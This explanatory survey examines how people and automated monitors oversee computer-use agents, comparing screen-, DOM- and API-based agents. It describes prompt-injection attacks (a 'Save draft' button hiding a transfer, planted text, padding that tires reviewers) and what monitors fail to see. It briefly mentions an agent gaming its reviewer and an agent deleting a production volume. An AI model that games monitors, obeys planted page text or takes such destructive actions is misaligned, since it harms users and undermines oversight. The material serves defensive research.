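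However, the checker doesn't have to use the same channel as the agent. The agents in *LegacyWorld* worked from screenshots, but a program that read the patient database found the wrong insurance number. Abrich also used database checks, with software that operated two medical applications through a Windows remote desktop and received only a compressed picture. Those checks found no wrongly saved record in 105 runs. The wrapper's checks of the picture stopped 40 runs without good reason, often because of a blinking cursor or a shift of one or two pixels.

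Checking an action's effect in the claims database requires access that an old insurance portal may not offer to outsiders. But the company that runs the portal could give a checking program a read-only account on the database, while the agent still sees only the screen.

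## What a person or monitor can see before an action

To prevent a mistaken payment, a person or program has to judge the action while it is still pending, because a read-back comes too late. They may see the agent's screen, or only a log line, a sentence the model wrote, or a record from the shop's server.

### Watching the agent's screen

Pixel-based agents seem the easiest to supervise. Most people can read a screenshot but few can read HTML or an API request, and the agent works from the same picture as the person watching it. If the agent is about to press "Place order" and the page shows an unexpected total of 61 dollars, the user can notice and stop the agent.

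People seem to like checking by eye. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three small studies of people checking Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that displays its browser, its screenshots and a written account of its steps. In the first study, four of the twelve participants said they preferred the visual parts, and one preferred the text.

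It is less certain that the agent and the user see the same thing. The agent's screenshot may be several seconds old, and a program may have shrunk it. The agent may also receive less of the page than the user sees. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design in which the browser withholds embedded frames from sites unrelated to the task. For example, an advertisement stays on the user's screen but never reaches the model, which protects the agent from any instructions in it. But if the lamp shop's delivery notice came from another company's site, a user who watched the agent ignore it couldn't tell whether the model had judged it irrelevant or had never received it. Chrome's first version of this design used a simpler rule that tracked only the sites where the agent could act.

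Users may look at the wrong part of a page even when they see the same page as the agent. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared people who used websites themselves with people who supervised an agent. The sites contained 16 kinds of dark patterns, which are designs that steer users into things they might not choose, such as a pre-ticked box. Supervisors could watch the agent's screen, read its written plan and take over at any time. The table shows how often people avoided five of the patterns.

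| Dark pattern | Working alone | Supervising the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful default settings | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Trick questions | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Hidden information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Forced registration | 40.0% | 25.0% |

Supervisors did better than people working alone on ten of the 16 patterns, matched them at 100% on four and did worse on two. The paper's text counts the four ties as improvements. The groups were small, probably about a dozen people per pattern. Much of the gain came from caution. Supervisors often ended the task when the agent did something unexpected, and this counted as avoiding the pattern even if they hadn't noticed it.

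People supervising an agent said they had seen no dark pattern in 66% of cases, compared with 59% for people working alone. Several supervisors looked only at the product the agent had picked. Thirteen participants had to guess why the agent made its choices. Eight said they switched between the plan and the screen and often missed actions while doing so. A supervisor who follows the agent to the "Place order" button might likewise never check which delivery option it chose.

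### Reading an action without the screen

Constant watching takes time, so many reviewers see only the pending action, in an approval prompt or a log. The last step of the lamp order could appear there in any of these forms:

| Agent | Pending action | What the reviewer still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel-based | `click (980, 630)` | the screen at that moment |
| DOM-based | `press e12, "Place order"` | what the form will send, and whether the label is right |
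| API-based, using the checkout API | `POST /checkout_sessions/cs_81/complete` | the items and total in session `cs_81` |
| API-based, running a script | `python finish_orders.py` | the script, and the data it will read when it runs |

The coordinates of a click don't show what it will do. Foerster and colleagues point out that the same click could log the user in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is at that point on the screen. A security policy therefore can't usefully allow or forbid `click (980, 630)` the way it can restrict an email tool to certain addresses. To make a log of clicks understandable, the program has to save the screenshot with each click and mark the position on it. Even then, the screenshot might show a button labelled "Place order" but not the data that the form will send.

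The `intent` field in Gemini's clicks gives the reviewer a description of the intended action alongside the coordinates. The field will therefore still read "place the order" if the click is about to land on something else.

An element action is easier to read because the log can include the control's name. But the name comes from the page, so the mislabelled lamp button would appear as `press e12, "Save for later"`.

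A call such as `send_email(to, subject, body)` shows the operation and its arguments, so a reviewer can judge it without a screenshot. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (Malik, Talasu and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to call tools. An MCP server can log who called which tool, when, and with what result, whereas an agent that types shell commands leaves only an unstructured command history.

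Malik and colleagues argue from the designs of the two systems and did not test how well reviewers understand either kind of log. Their claim that command-line agents don't support human approval assumes an unrestricted shell, but a program can require approval before passing commands to the shell. When Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* appeared, Claude Code by default asked the user before running commands.

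Explicit arguments help only if the reviewer can understand them. The `complete` request for the lamps contains a session number and payment data, but not the item names or the total. The volume number in the PocketOS request was no clearer. A program can look up the record and put a readable description beside the request, such as "2 desk lamps, standard delivery, 53 dollars" or "storage volume, production". The reviewer then relies on the lookup as well as the request.

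One approval can also cover many effects. Suppose the script in the table contains these lines:

```python
for order in open_orders():
    if order.total < 60:
        complete(order)
```

A script that is easy to read may place one order or fifty, depending on which orders are open when it runs. The program that runs the script could first list the orders that the script would place and ask the user to approve them. The program would then have to limit the script to those orders, because another order could open before the script runs.

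### How often people catch mistakes

Agents that work through commands and tools can also produce more permission requests than anyone wants to read. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced the user with a classifier (a model that decides which actions to block) as the default reviewer on Claude Code's Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. The announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic notes that most of the requests are probably harmless, so this figure doesn't prove that users are careless.

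Anthropic also tested whether people would block dangerous commands. According to an article by Hyrax, they blocked only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

People may overestimate how closely they check. In a survey of software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 70.1% reported paying close attention to permission requests, but 30.8% reviewed changes step by step. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study, found that developers did little monitoring while an agent was running. Their oversight also included revising the plan beforehand and reviewing the result afterwards.

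Asking users for confirmation less often might help. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends asking when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's usual scope. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, so they may read plans more carefully than single commands, although they can also reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

Approving an agent's plan doesn't replace watching for problems as it works. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites using four oversight strategies. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies didn't improve people's ability to stop such an action as much once it was visible.

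People also miss errors when they have time and plenty of evidence. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' last study, twelve people each judged eight finished answers from Magentic-UI, half of which were wrong. They had about five minutes per answer, could see every screenshot and step, and could search the web. Going by the paper's percentages, they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with the ordinary interface and 13 of 24 with a redesigned one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

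The redesign cut the average time for catching an error from 271 to 230 seconds. But when people missed an error, they were more confident with the new interface (4.8 on a seven-point scale) than with the old one (3.6).

In an earlier study by the same researchers, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's steps looked reasonable. One participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart held two. In another task, the agent couldn't find a child's ticket price in six runs, so it estimated one, and only three of the six participants noticed.

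Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found a similar pattern when 36 people worked with a coding agent. Participants readily noticed faults that made a test fail, but often missed faults that passed the tests, while remaining confident in their judgement. In both studies, people checked finished work. Someone who approves a single action has less to read but no result to inspect.

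### Who writes the approval prompt

Many products ask the user to approve important actions, but this protects the user only if the prompt describes the action correctly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Operator asks before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some risky tasks. Chrome's agent asks before it visits certain banking or medical sites or signs in with a saved password, and it is designed to pause before a purchase or a message.

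Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, write the problem down as a formula. Let $\theta(a)$ stand for the true details of action $a$, such as its operation, destination, recipient and amount, and let $\sigma$ be the description that the user sees. In a typical prompt,

$$\sigma = f(\ell, m),$$

where $\ell$ is a label from the page and $m$ is text from the model. The true details $\theta(a)$ don't appear in the formula, so nothing ties the description to the action.

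A confirmation prompt can be wrong even without an attacker. If the lamp total has risen since the agent read it, the prompt will still show the old total, as in "Order two lamps for 53 dollars?" If the model has confused the Orders table with the Invoices table, the prompt will name the intended table rather than the one the action will change. In both cases, the user is approving the model's mistaken description of the action.

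An attacker who controls a page can label a button "Save draft" when its form sends money, or plant text that leads the model to write a harmless-sounding summary of a harmful action. An attacker can also use padding to push the important part of a prompt out of view. The Singapore Consensus cites work that anticipates attacks that tire reviewers with requests until they stop reading them.

### The Verifiable Action Card

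Irshad and colleagues propose to build the description from the action itself and the user's typed instruction $I$:

$$\sigma = g(\theta(a), I).$$

Their program, which runs in a browser, does this in four steps:

1. **Read the form.** Before a click that would submit a form, the program reads the form's destination and field values, including hidden fields. It does not rely on the button's label to find out what the click will do.
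2. **Compare it with the instruction.** If the user never mentioned the recipient or the amount, the program marks the details as coming from the page and adds a warning. It also adds one if the user only asked for information but the agent is about to send or change something.
3. **Show a card outside the page.** The card appears in the browser's own interface, where the page can't cover or restyle it, and "Deny" is the default answer.
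4. **Check again at dispatch.** When the request is about to leave the browser, the program compares its recipient and amount with those that the user approved. If they differ, it stops the action and shows the card again.

In one test, the user asks the agent to save a bank transfer as a draft, but the "Save draft" button submits a hidden transfer:

| | Prompt based on the label | Verifiable Action Card |
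|---|---|---|
| Operation | save draft | transfer |
| Recipient | not shown | an outside address that the user never named |
| Amount | not shown | 5000 |
| Warning | no | yes |

The trial used 24 scenarios, of which 13 were attacks and 11 were legitimate tasks. These are the combined results for five models:

| Approval step | Successful attacks | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% |
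| Prompt based on the page's label | 72% | 77% |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% |

The paper gives two ranges for attacks without an approval step, 68–100% and 80–100%. Its results for individual models match the first range, since they include 68% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 100% comes from Qwen3.6-27B, which was tested in only seven trials. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120B ran the full set of scenarios. The paper calls all five models open-weight, but Gemini 2.5 Flash is not.

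In this trial, fixed rules simulated the user who approved or denied actions. With the card, the simulated user denied every action that had a warning. With the label-based prompt, it denied an action only if the text named an alarming operation that wasn't part of the task, so the 72% depends partly on how easy the researchers made it to fool the simulated user. The 0% shows that the program flagged or stopped every attack the agents attempted, but real users might dismiss some of the warnings. They could also get used to the card, which appeared about once per legitimate task. Irshad and colleagues say that a study with people is still needed.

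With the card in place, agents still attempted the harmful action in 76% of attack trials, so the protection didn't depend on the model recognising an attack. In one scenario, the page replaced the recipient after the user had given approval. The label-based prompt let the change through, but the card's check at dispatch stopped it. The program also marks page text as untrusted before the model reads it, but every attack still failed when the researchers removed that step.

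The card shows what a form contains, which may not match what the action will do. The lamp shop's form has only a quantity field. The total is just text on the page, and the server calculates what to charge. The card's published rules treat a field named `qty` as an amount, so the card would show an amount of 2 and no total. The user couldn't tell from the card that the total had risen to 61 dollars.

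If the form did include the total, the rules would flag an acceptable order of 53, because the user asked for a total below 60 and never mentioned 53. In the trial, the card blocked no legitimate actions, but the legitimate tasks either named the recipient and amount in the instruction or didn't need them.

The card was built for an agent that reads the DOM. A pixel-based agent in a browser could probably use it too, because the browser can look up which element lies under a click. In a remote-desktop window, the program would have no form to read.

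### What automated monitors receive

A second model or a program can also approve actions, and it doesn't tire. Hyrax reports that Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands that people had judged, or 89%, and that its rate stayed steady through long sessions. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the figure doesn't cover errors that the classifier has no way to see. Those depend on what a monitor receives:

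| What the monitor receives | Example | Can it catch a rise to 61 dollars that the agent missed? | Can text on the page mislead it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own view | OpenAI's reviewer for Codex | no, if its only source is the old total | yes |
| The proposed action, without page content | Google's critic for Chrome | only if the action's details include the new total | not directly |
| State that it reads for itself | a program that fetches the checkout session | yes | no, if it compares only numbers from the server |

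When Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, tries to act outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it can work freely, a reviewer can decide for the user whether to allow it. OpenAI describes the reviewer as another Codex agent. It receives the exact action awaiting approval and a shortened transcript with the user's messages and relevant tool results, so it can tell a deletion the user requested from one nobody requested. But if a tool result is out of date or contains planted instructions, the reviewer may rely on the same bad text as the agent. The click guard that compares a model's reasoning with part of its screenshot has the same weakness.

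OpenAI also watches for attempts by Codex to game the reviewer and stops a run after repeated refusals. To test whether the reviewer was too strict, the company used actions that its own users had approved in March 2026. It tested safety partly on artificial cases, because its internal traffic contained too few dangerous ones.

Google's critic receives much less. Parker describes it as a separate Gemini model that gets only metadata about the proposed action and no unfiltered web content, so a page can't plant instructions in it directly. The critic vetoes actions that don't serve the user's goal. The agent then tries another plan and can return control to the user after repeated failures. Google Cloud later described the same arrangement for Chrome's auto browse feature.

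Parker doesn't say what the metadata contains. If it includes only the button's label, "Save draft", the disguised transfer will look harmless to the critic too. If it also includes the form's recipient and amount, the critic could flag it.

Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code also makes its decisions without seeing the results of tool calls, according to *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code*. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in total, the program asks the user. Hiding the results keeps instructions planted in files or web pages away from the classifier, but it can also hide the one fact that makes an action dangerous. For example, an agent might look up a storage volume, get a result that includes the word "production", and then try to delete the volume. The classifier would see only a request to delete a volume with a long number.

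A monitor that reads the state directly can get the facts it needs without relying on the agent's view. Before the `complete` request, a short program could fetch the checkout session and compare the quantity and total with the user's instruction. Before a deletion, it could query the hosting company for the environment the volume belongs to. The program in OpenAI's parcel exercise made a similar check for clicks by looking up the permitted control on the live page.

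Someone has to decide in advance which record the program should fetch and which values are acceptable. This is practical for payments and deletions, but harder for a request such as "tidy up my files". The program also needs permission to read the record. If a price rises just after the check, only a conditional write would catch it.

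## What each kind of agent can do, and at what cost

The lamp order is easiest to check when the agent places it through the checkout API, because a program can read the request before it goes out and fetch the order afterwards. But if the user also wants a name engraved on each lamp, and the shop offers engraving only through a preview editor on its website, an agent restricted to the API can't order the engraving.

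An agent's success rate therefore depends on how many tasks its interface supports, as well as on how well it uses the interface. If the interface supports a share $c$ of the tasks, and the agent completes a share $r$ of those, then it completes a share

$$p = c \cdot r$$

of all tasks. An API-based agent might complete 97% of the tasks that its API supports, but if the API supports only 60% of them, the overall rate is 58%. A pixel-based agent that can attempt every task and succeeds three times out of four would do better. Published comparisons seem to contradict each other partly because some of them hold $c$ fixed and others don't.

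### Code first on long desktop tasks

Yang and colleagues tested StateAct, their code-first agent, on OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 long desktop tasks. They compared it with the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, working from screenshots, and with a version that had only a command line.

| Agent | Tasks fully correct | Partial credit | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | 20.6% | 54.8% | about $72 |
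| StateAct | 26.9% | 61.6% | about $7.80 |
| Command line only | 15.7% | 45.9% | – |

The gain of 6.3 percentage points is about seven tasks, which is small enough to be due to chance. The cost saving is much clearer. StateAct took more model turns per task than the screenshot agent (155 against 103), but each turn cost about 5 cents instead of 70 cents. The $72 figure comes from the paper that introduced the benchmark, so the two costs are from separate runs by separate teams.

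The comparison keeps the model and the tasks the same but changes the program around the model. StateAct has helpers, a checklist and a finish gate. In a closer test, a version of StateAct whose main model had to operate the screen itself got 18.5% of tasks fully correct.

The command-line version also lacked the helpers and the finish gate, so its low score doesn't isolate the effect of the missing screen. The full agent used its screen helper in only 28 of the 108 tasks, but when Yang and colleagues replaced that helper with a smaller model of their own, partial credit fell to 43.2%, below the screenshot agent's score.

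StateAct completed none of the tasks that required interaction with a person, because it never asks the user anything. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older and weaker model working from screenshots, completed 16.7% of them. An agent that reads the state directly can also still misunderstand it. Yang and colleagues attributed 38 of StateAct's 79 imperfect results mainly to reasoning errors, such as a wrong value or a misread instruction.

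### Terminal, browser and ready-made tools

Business software often has an extensive API, so it gives API-based agents a better chance. Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, ran 729 tasks on three platforms: ServiceNow for IT support, GitLab for software projects and ERPNext for business administration. The researchers work at ServiceNow. They gave each of four models three ways to work:

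- **Ready-made tools:** the agent picks from a list of operations that an existing MCP server offers.
- **Browser:** the agent operates the website through Playwright, with access to the accessibility tree and screenshots.
- **Terminal:** the agent writes its own commands and sends requests directly to the platform's API.

The table gives the share of tasks completed and the average cost per task.

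| Model | Ready-made tools | Browser | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9%, $0.51 | 72.2%, $3.29 | 72.7%, $0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2%, $0.58 | 79.9%, $3.97 | 78.7%, $1.22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8%, $0.23 | 73.4%, $0.43 | 73.5%, $0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1%, $0.11 | 68.9%, $0.69 | 77.5%, $0.09 |

Three of the models succeeded about equally often in the browser and the terminal, and only Gemini did clearly better in the terminal. The browser agents cost between 2.3 and 7.7 times as much as the terminal agents. Because the browser agents could press elements by reference, these results are weak evidence about agents that work only from pixels.

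A low price per attempt can be misleading. Dividing the average cost by the success rate gives the cost per completed task. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a completed task costs about $1.55 using ready-made tools, $0.77 using the terminal and $4.56 using the browser. On OSWorld 2.0, a fully correct task costs about $29 with StateAct and $350 with the screenshot agent. These figures leave out the cost of checking which runs succeeded.

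The agents with ready-made tools did worst because the tools often didn't cover the task. In one run, an agent that had to order an iPad found it in the catalogue but had no tool for placing an order, so it created a support ticket instead. ServiceNow's server offered 83 specialised tools, and agents completed only 11.5% to 18.5% of the tasks there. ERPNext's server offered seven general tools for reading and changing any type of record, and agents did much better. When Bechard and colleagues replaced the specialised tools with a single tool that could send any API request, most of the gap between these agents and those using a terminal disappeared. The choice of tools therefore limited these agents, and the MCP format itself had little effect.

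Some actions are also hard or impossible to do from the terminal. The terminal agent failed all ten ServiceNow tasks in which an administrator had to act as another user, a feature called impersonation. It sent a request to what looked like the right address and received a success code, but nothing changed, because impersonation depends on cookies in the browser session. In the browser, impersonation takes two clicks. Bechard and colleagues also describe a drag-and-drop workflow editor that has no public API, though none of their test tasks used it.

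With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ServiceNow, the terminal agent solved 55 tasks that the browser agent failed, and the browser agent solved 51 that the terminal agent failed. Always choosing the right agent for each task would have solved 89.1% of the 330 tasks, compared with 73.6% for the terminal agent alone. Some of that potential gain is luck, since two runs of the same agent can also succeed on different tasks.

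An agent with both interfaces achieved little of this gain. Using Sonnet, it completed 72.1% of the ServiceNow tasks at four times the terminal agent's cost. It made 82% of its calls in the browser, although its instructions recommended the terminal for working with data. On tasks that involved filtering a list, it made 30 to 50 browser calls to do what the terminal agent did in a few requests. Claude Opus 4.6 chose between the interfaces better and reached 83.0%, compared with 79.1% with the terminal alone.

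### The same operations through a screen or an API

In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) avoided the coverage problem by building both interfaces themselves. They wrote software for four tasks from research competitions, such as finding a place in a 3D building or marking an object in a video. A Gemini Flash model could perform the same operations with a mouse and keyboard or through a text API.

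| Task | API | Screen | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigating a 3D scene | 83.9 | 85.2 | +1.3 |
| Navigating with a guide's help | 67.4 | 63.4 | −4.0 |
| Selecting part of a 3D scan | 26.7 | 28.1 | +1.4 |
| Marking objects in a video | 95.8 | 94.6 | −1.2 |

Each row uses its own competition's measure, so only the differences between the two interfaces can be compared across rows. These differences are small and don't consistently favour either interface, and Aggarwal and Welleck report no margins of error for them. The researchers also gave the screens clear controls designed for an agent, whereas an ordinary website may have cookie notices, tiny icons and identical "Apply" buttons.

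Aggarwal and Welleck support their case for ordinary software by citing *ApprenticeBench*, a 2026 post on NeoCognition's own blog. In one passage they say that the strongest agents perform comparably through screens and APIs, and in another they say that performance through screens is "comparable or higher". They don't give the scores, the agents tested or the operations each interface offered. The citation is therefore a reason to expect that strong agents can now use screens well, but it doesn't show whether screens beat APIs on equal terms.

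### Why the results differ

Other comparisons are more similar to the business-software study. *MCPWorld* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 201 tasks with screen controls, MCP tools or both. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) used 440 tasks in 18 applications, with the same goals, starting states and final checks for the graphical and command-line interfaces.

| Comparison | Same model | Same tasks | Same operations available |
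|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | yes | yes | no, and the surrounding program differs |
| Bechard and colleagues | yes | yes | no |
| *MCPWorld* | yes | yes | no |
| Aggarwal and Welleck | yes | yes | yes |

When the operations differ, the result depends on both $c$ and $r$. *GUI vs. CLI* concludes that screen agents struggle to interact reliably over long workflows, while command-line agents are limited by which functions their skills cover. In the formula, this means screen agents are limited mostly by $r$ and command-line agents mostly by $c$.

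Task length explains part of the difference. A long task gives a screen agent more chances to misread or misclick, and its growing history of screenshots takes more compute to process. On OSWorld-Verified, which has shorter tasks, StateAct completed 78.4% of them and the screenshot agent 77.3%. But length can't explain all of it, because StateAct led in partial credit by 12.9 points on AndroidWorld and 18.8 on MobileWorld, two phone benchmarks that Yang and colleagues also treat as less demanding than OSWorld 2.0.

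Desktop tasks may also depend on **hidden state**, such as a formula or a record in another folder, while in Aggarwal and Welleck's tasks the agent mostly needs what it can see, such as a doorway or a drawer handle. Yang and colleagues report that StateAct's lead is largest on tasks with many records or conflicting sources. However, that pattern comes from comparisons with other models, because the Opus 4.8 screenshot agent has no published scores by task type.

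**Newer models** are better at clicking, which narrows the gap when both interfaces offer the same operations. Aggarwal and Welleck cite their own earlier work, in which the gap shrank across generations of Claude. But a better model still can't call a function its tools don't include. In Bechard and colleagues' study, terminal agents outscored agents with ready-made tools by 34.7 to 40.4 points across all four models.

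Costs are even harder to attribute to the interface. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026), seven agent programs did the same six-step job on a code repository. Even when all seven used only the command line, the two simplest programs were 5 to 28 times cheaper than the other five. StateAct's ninefold saving is within that range, so we can't attribute all of it to reading state instead of pixels.

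The same study found that MCP tools cost from 0.43 to 29 times as much as the command line across 13 matched pairs. Agents often ignored the interface they had been told to use, so a fair comparison has to record which calls they made. The median failed run used 181,806 input tokens, compared with 81,510 for the median completed run.

### How much of a program agents can call

Peng (2026), in *Agent-Callable Feature Coverage*, proposes a way to measure coverage for a whole product. Peng lists the things a person can do with it, such as "export a video", and gives each function three scores from 0 to 3:

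- **Accessibility**, $A$: whether an agent can call the function through an official interface. Simulated clicks don't count.
- **Discoverability**, $D$: whether the documentation lets an agent find and understand it.
- **Controllability**, $C$: whether the agent can use it safely. A function scores 1 for permissions of limited scope, 2 for labels that distinguish reading from destructive actions, and 3 for human confirmation, recovery procedures and an audit trail.

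If $F$ is the set of functions, then

$$\text{callable coverage} = \frac{|\{f \in F : A(f) \ge 2\}|}{|F|}, \qquad \text{readiness} = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F} \frac{A(f) + D(f) + C(f)}{9}.$$

For a lamp shop with only three functions, the scores might be:

| Function | $A$ | $D$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place an order | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Cancel an order | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Engrave a name | 0 | 0 | 0 |

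Callable coverage is 2/3 (67%), but readiness is 9/27 (33%). Peng found the same pattern in 30 real products. Most had moderate API coverage but did worse on documentation for agents and on safety controls.

Each function counts equally in both measures, so a missing "cancel order" function lowers the score only as much as a missing colour theme. The sum can also hide a serious weakness, because good documentation can make up for missing safety controls. A buyer would do better to look at the three scores separately.

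Peng also ran tasks on ten locally installed products. Agents restricted to APIs completed 56 of 58 tasks whose functions had a suitable interface, and 50 of 58 with reduced documentation. They completed none of the tasks whose functions had no interface. Agents therefore rarely have trouble calling an available function, at least when the task needs a single function with good documentation.

Developers can increase coverage by adding commands to existing software. *A Decade in a Day* (2026) describes a method that generates such commands automatically and tests them. The method creates separate commands for reading a document's state, which a checking program could also use. It also returns error messages with instructions for how the agent can proceed.

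Seeing the screen doesn't guarantee access either. *RADAR* (Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda, 2026), a World Bank study of 166 countries, tested whether agents could reach an online government service, usually the one for birth certificates. Some agents read the page structure and others worked from screenshots. In every country, chatbots scored higher for explaining services than agents did for reaching them. Both scores run from 0 to 10 but use different criteria, so the size of the gap means little. The study identifies obstacles such as unstable links, content that loads through scripts, and controls that block bots. It notes that some of these may be legitimate security measures.

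### Tools that a web page offers

WebMCP is a proposed browser feature that lets a website offer functions to an agent on the page itself. The lamp shop could register a tool like this, modelled on an example in Google Chrome Labs' *WebMCP*, a demonstration site:

```js
await document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "placeOrder",
  description: "Order lamps from this shop.",
  inputSchema: { /* product, quantity, delivery */ },
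  annotations: { readOnlyHint: false },
  execute: async (input) => api.placeOrder(input)
});
```

The agent gets a list of the page's tools from the browser, then calls `placeOrder` with a product, a quantity and a delivery method. The browser runs the shop's function in the page, using the customer's existing login. *WebMCP*, an unofficial community guide, contrasts this with a separate server connection, which bypasses the page. With WebMCP, the user can stay on the page and watch.

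As of December 2026, WebMCP is still experimental. It is a draft from a community group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body. *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* (Nabors, 2026) explains that the draft is not a standard or on the formal path to becoming one. In September, WebMCP was available in ChatGPT's built-in browser and in a Chrome origin trial, which lets registered websites use an unfinished feature with ordinary visitors. Edge supported it only if users switched on a setting. By 2 December, Microsoft's *Expose site actions to AI agents with WebMCP* (2026) explained how live sites could join a trial in Edge too.

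WebMCP's details are still changing, and browser makers removed or replaced several of its functions during 2026. Chrome for Developers' *WebMCP* describes two APIs, and Microsoft's documentation covers both JavaScript and HTML forms. According to the community guide, however, the specification defines only the JavaScript version.

Google Chrome Labs presents WebMCP as faster and more secure than reading a page, and contrasts about 40 DOM nodes with three tools. This comparison illustrates the idea with one small booking form and doesn't measure the difference across websites. The shop also writes each tool's name and description, so a dishonest shop can mislead an agent there as easily as it can with a button's label. An agent can call only the tools the shop registers, the same limit that held back the agents with ready-made tools. If the shop registers no tool for engraving, the agent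 might still have to use the page.

### Warnings that exist only on screen

Suppose the user bought the same two lamps an hour ago. The shop's page would show a dialog: "You have already ordered these today. Order again?" If the page's code checks for repeat orders but the server doesn't, an agent that uses the checkout API will place the second order without seeing the dialog.

| How the agent changes the state | Dialog on the page | Rule on the server |
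|---|---|---|
| By clicking through the page | appears | applies |
| Through the shop's API | does not appear | applies, if the API uses the same rule |
| By writing to the database or file directly | does not appear | does not apply |

The last row is relevant to code-first agents. In one successful run, StateAct wrote a calendar file in code and used the screen only to check how the calendar looked. If the calendar program warned about clashes only when someone added an appointment by hand, the agent would not have seen the warning.

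At the time of the PocketOS deletion, Railway's dashboard let customers undo a deletion, but its API did not.

An API can also make a safeguard easy to misunderstand. One agent in Bechard and colleagues' study noted for later use that ERPNext's setting `so_required=1` allows invoices without a sales order, the opposite of what the name suggests. An agent that relied on the name could disable the check while trying to enable it.

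There is little evidence on how often agents skip warnings in this way. Bechard and colleagues examined every request that changed data and found that unintended changes were rare for both terminal and browser agents. But they would not have counted an order that the agent meant to place, even if a dialog would have given a person reason to stop.

A warning on screen doesn't guarantee caution, because an agent can click "Order again" without considering the warning. Some screens also steer users towards a worse choice, for example with a pre-ticked newsletter box, which an API order might avoid. A click in a logged-in browser is still subject to the server's permission checks, and the server can log the resulting request, so Peng's claim that screen agents operate outside a program's permissions and audit trail is too general. However, the log may attribute the action to the user without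 showing that an agent was involved.

WebMCP doesn't automatically preserve on-screen warnings. In Google Chrome Labs' example, the tool passes the booking straight to the site's own API. According to the demonstration, the user stays involved to give permission and confirm, but a dialog attached to the ordinary "Place order" button won't open unless the tool's code opens it. The `readOnlyHint` label indicates to the browser whether a tool changes anything, but again the shop supplies the label.

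The shop can protect every route that goes through its server by moving the check there. The server would refuse a repeat order, return the reason, and accept a second request only with a confirmation. But the agent could send that confirmation itself, so if a person is meant to decide, the shop or the browser has to get it directly from the user.
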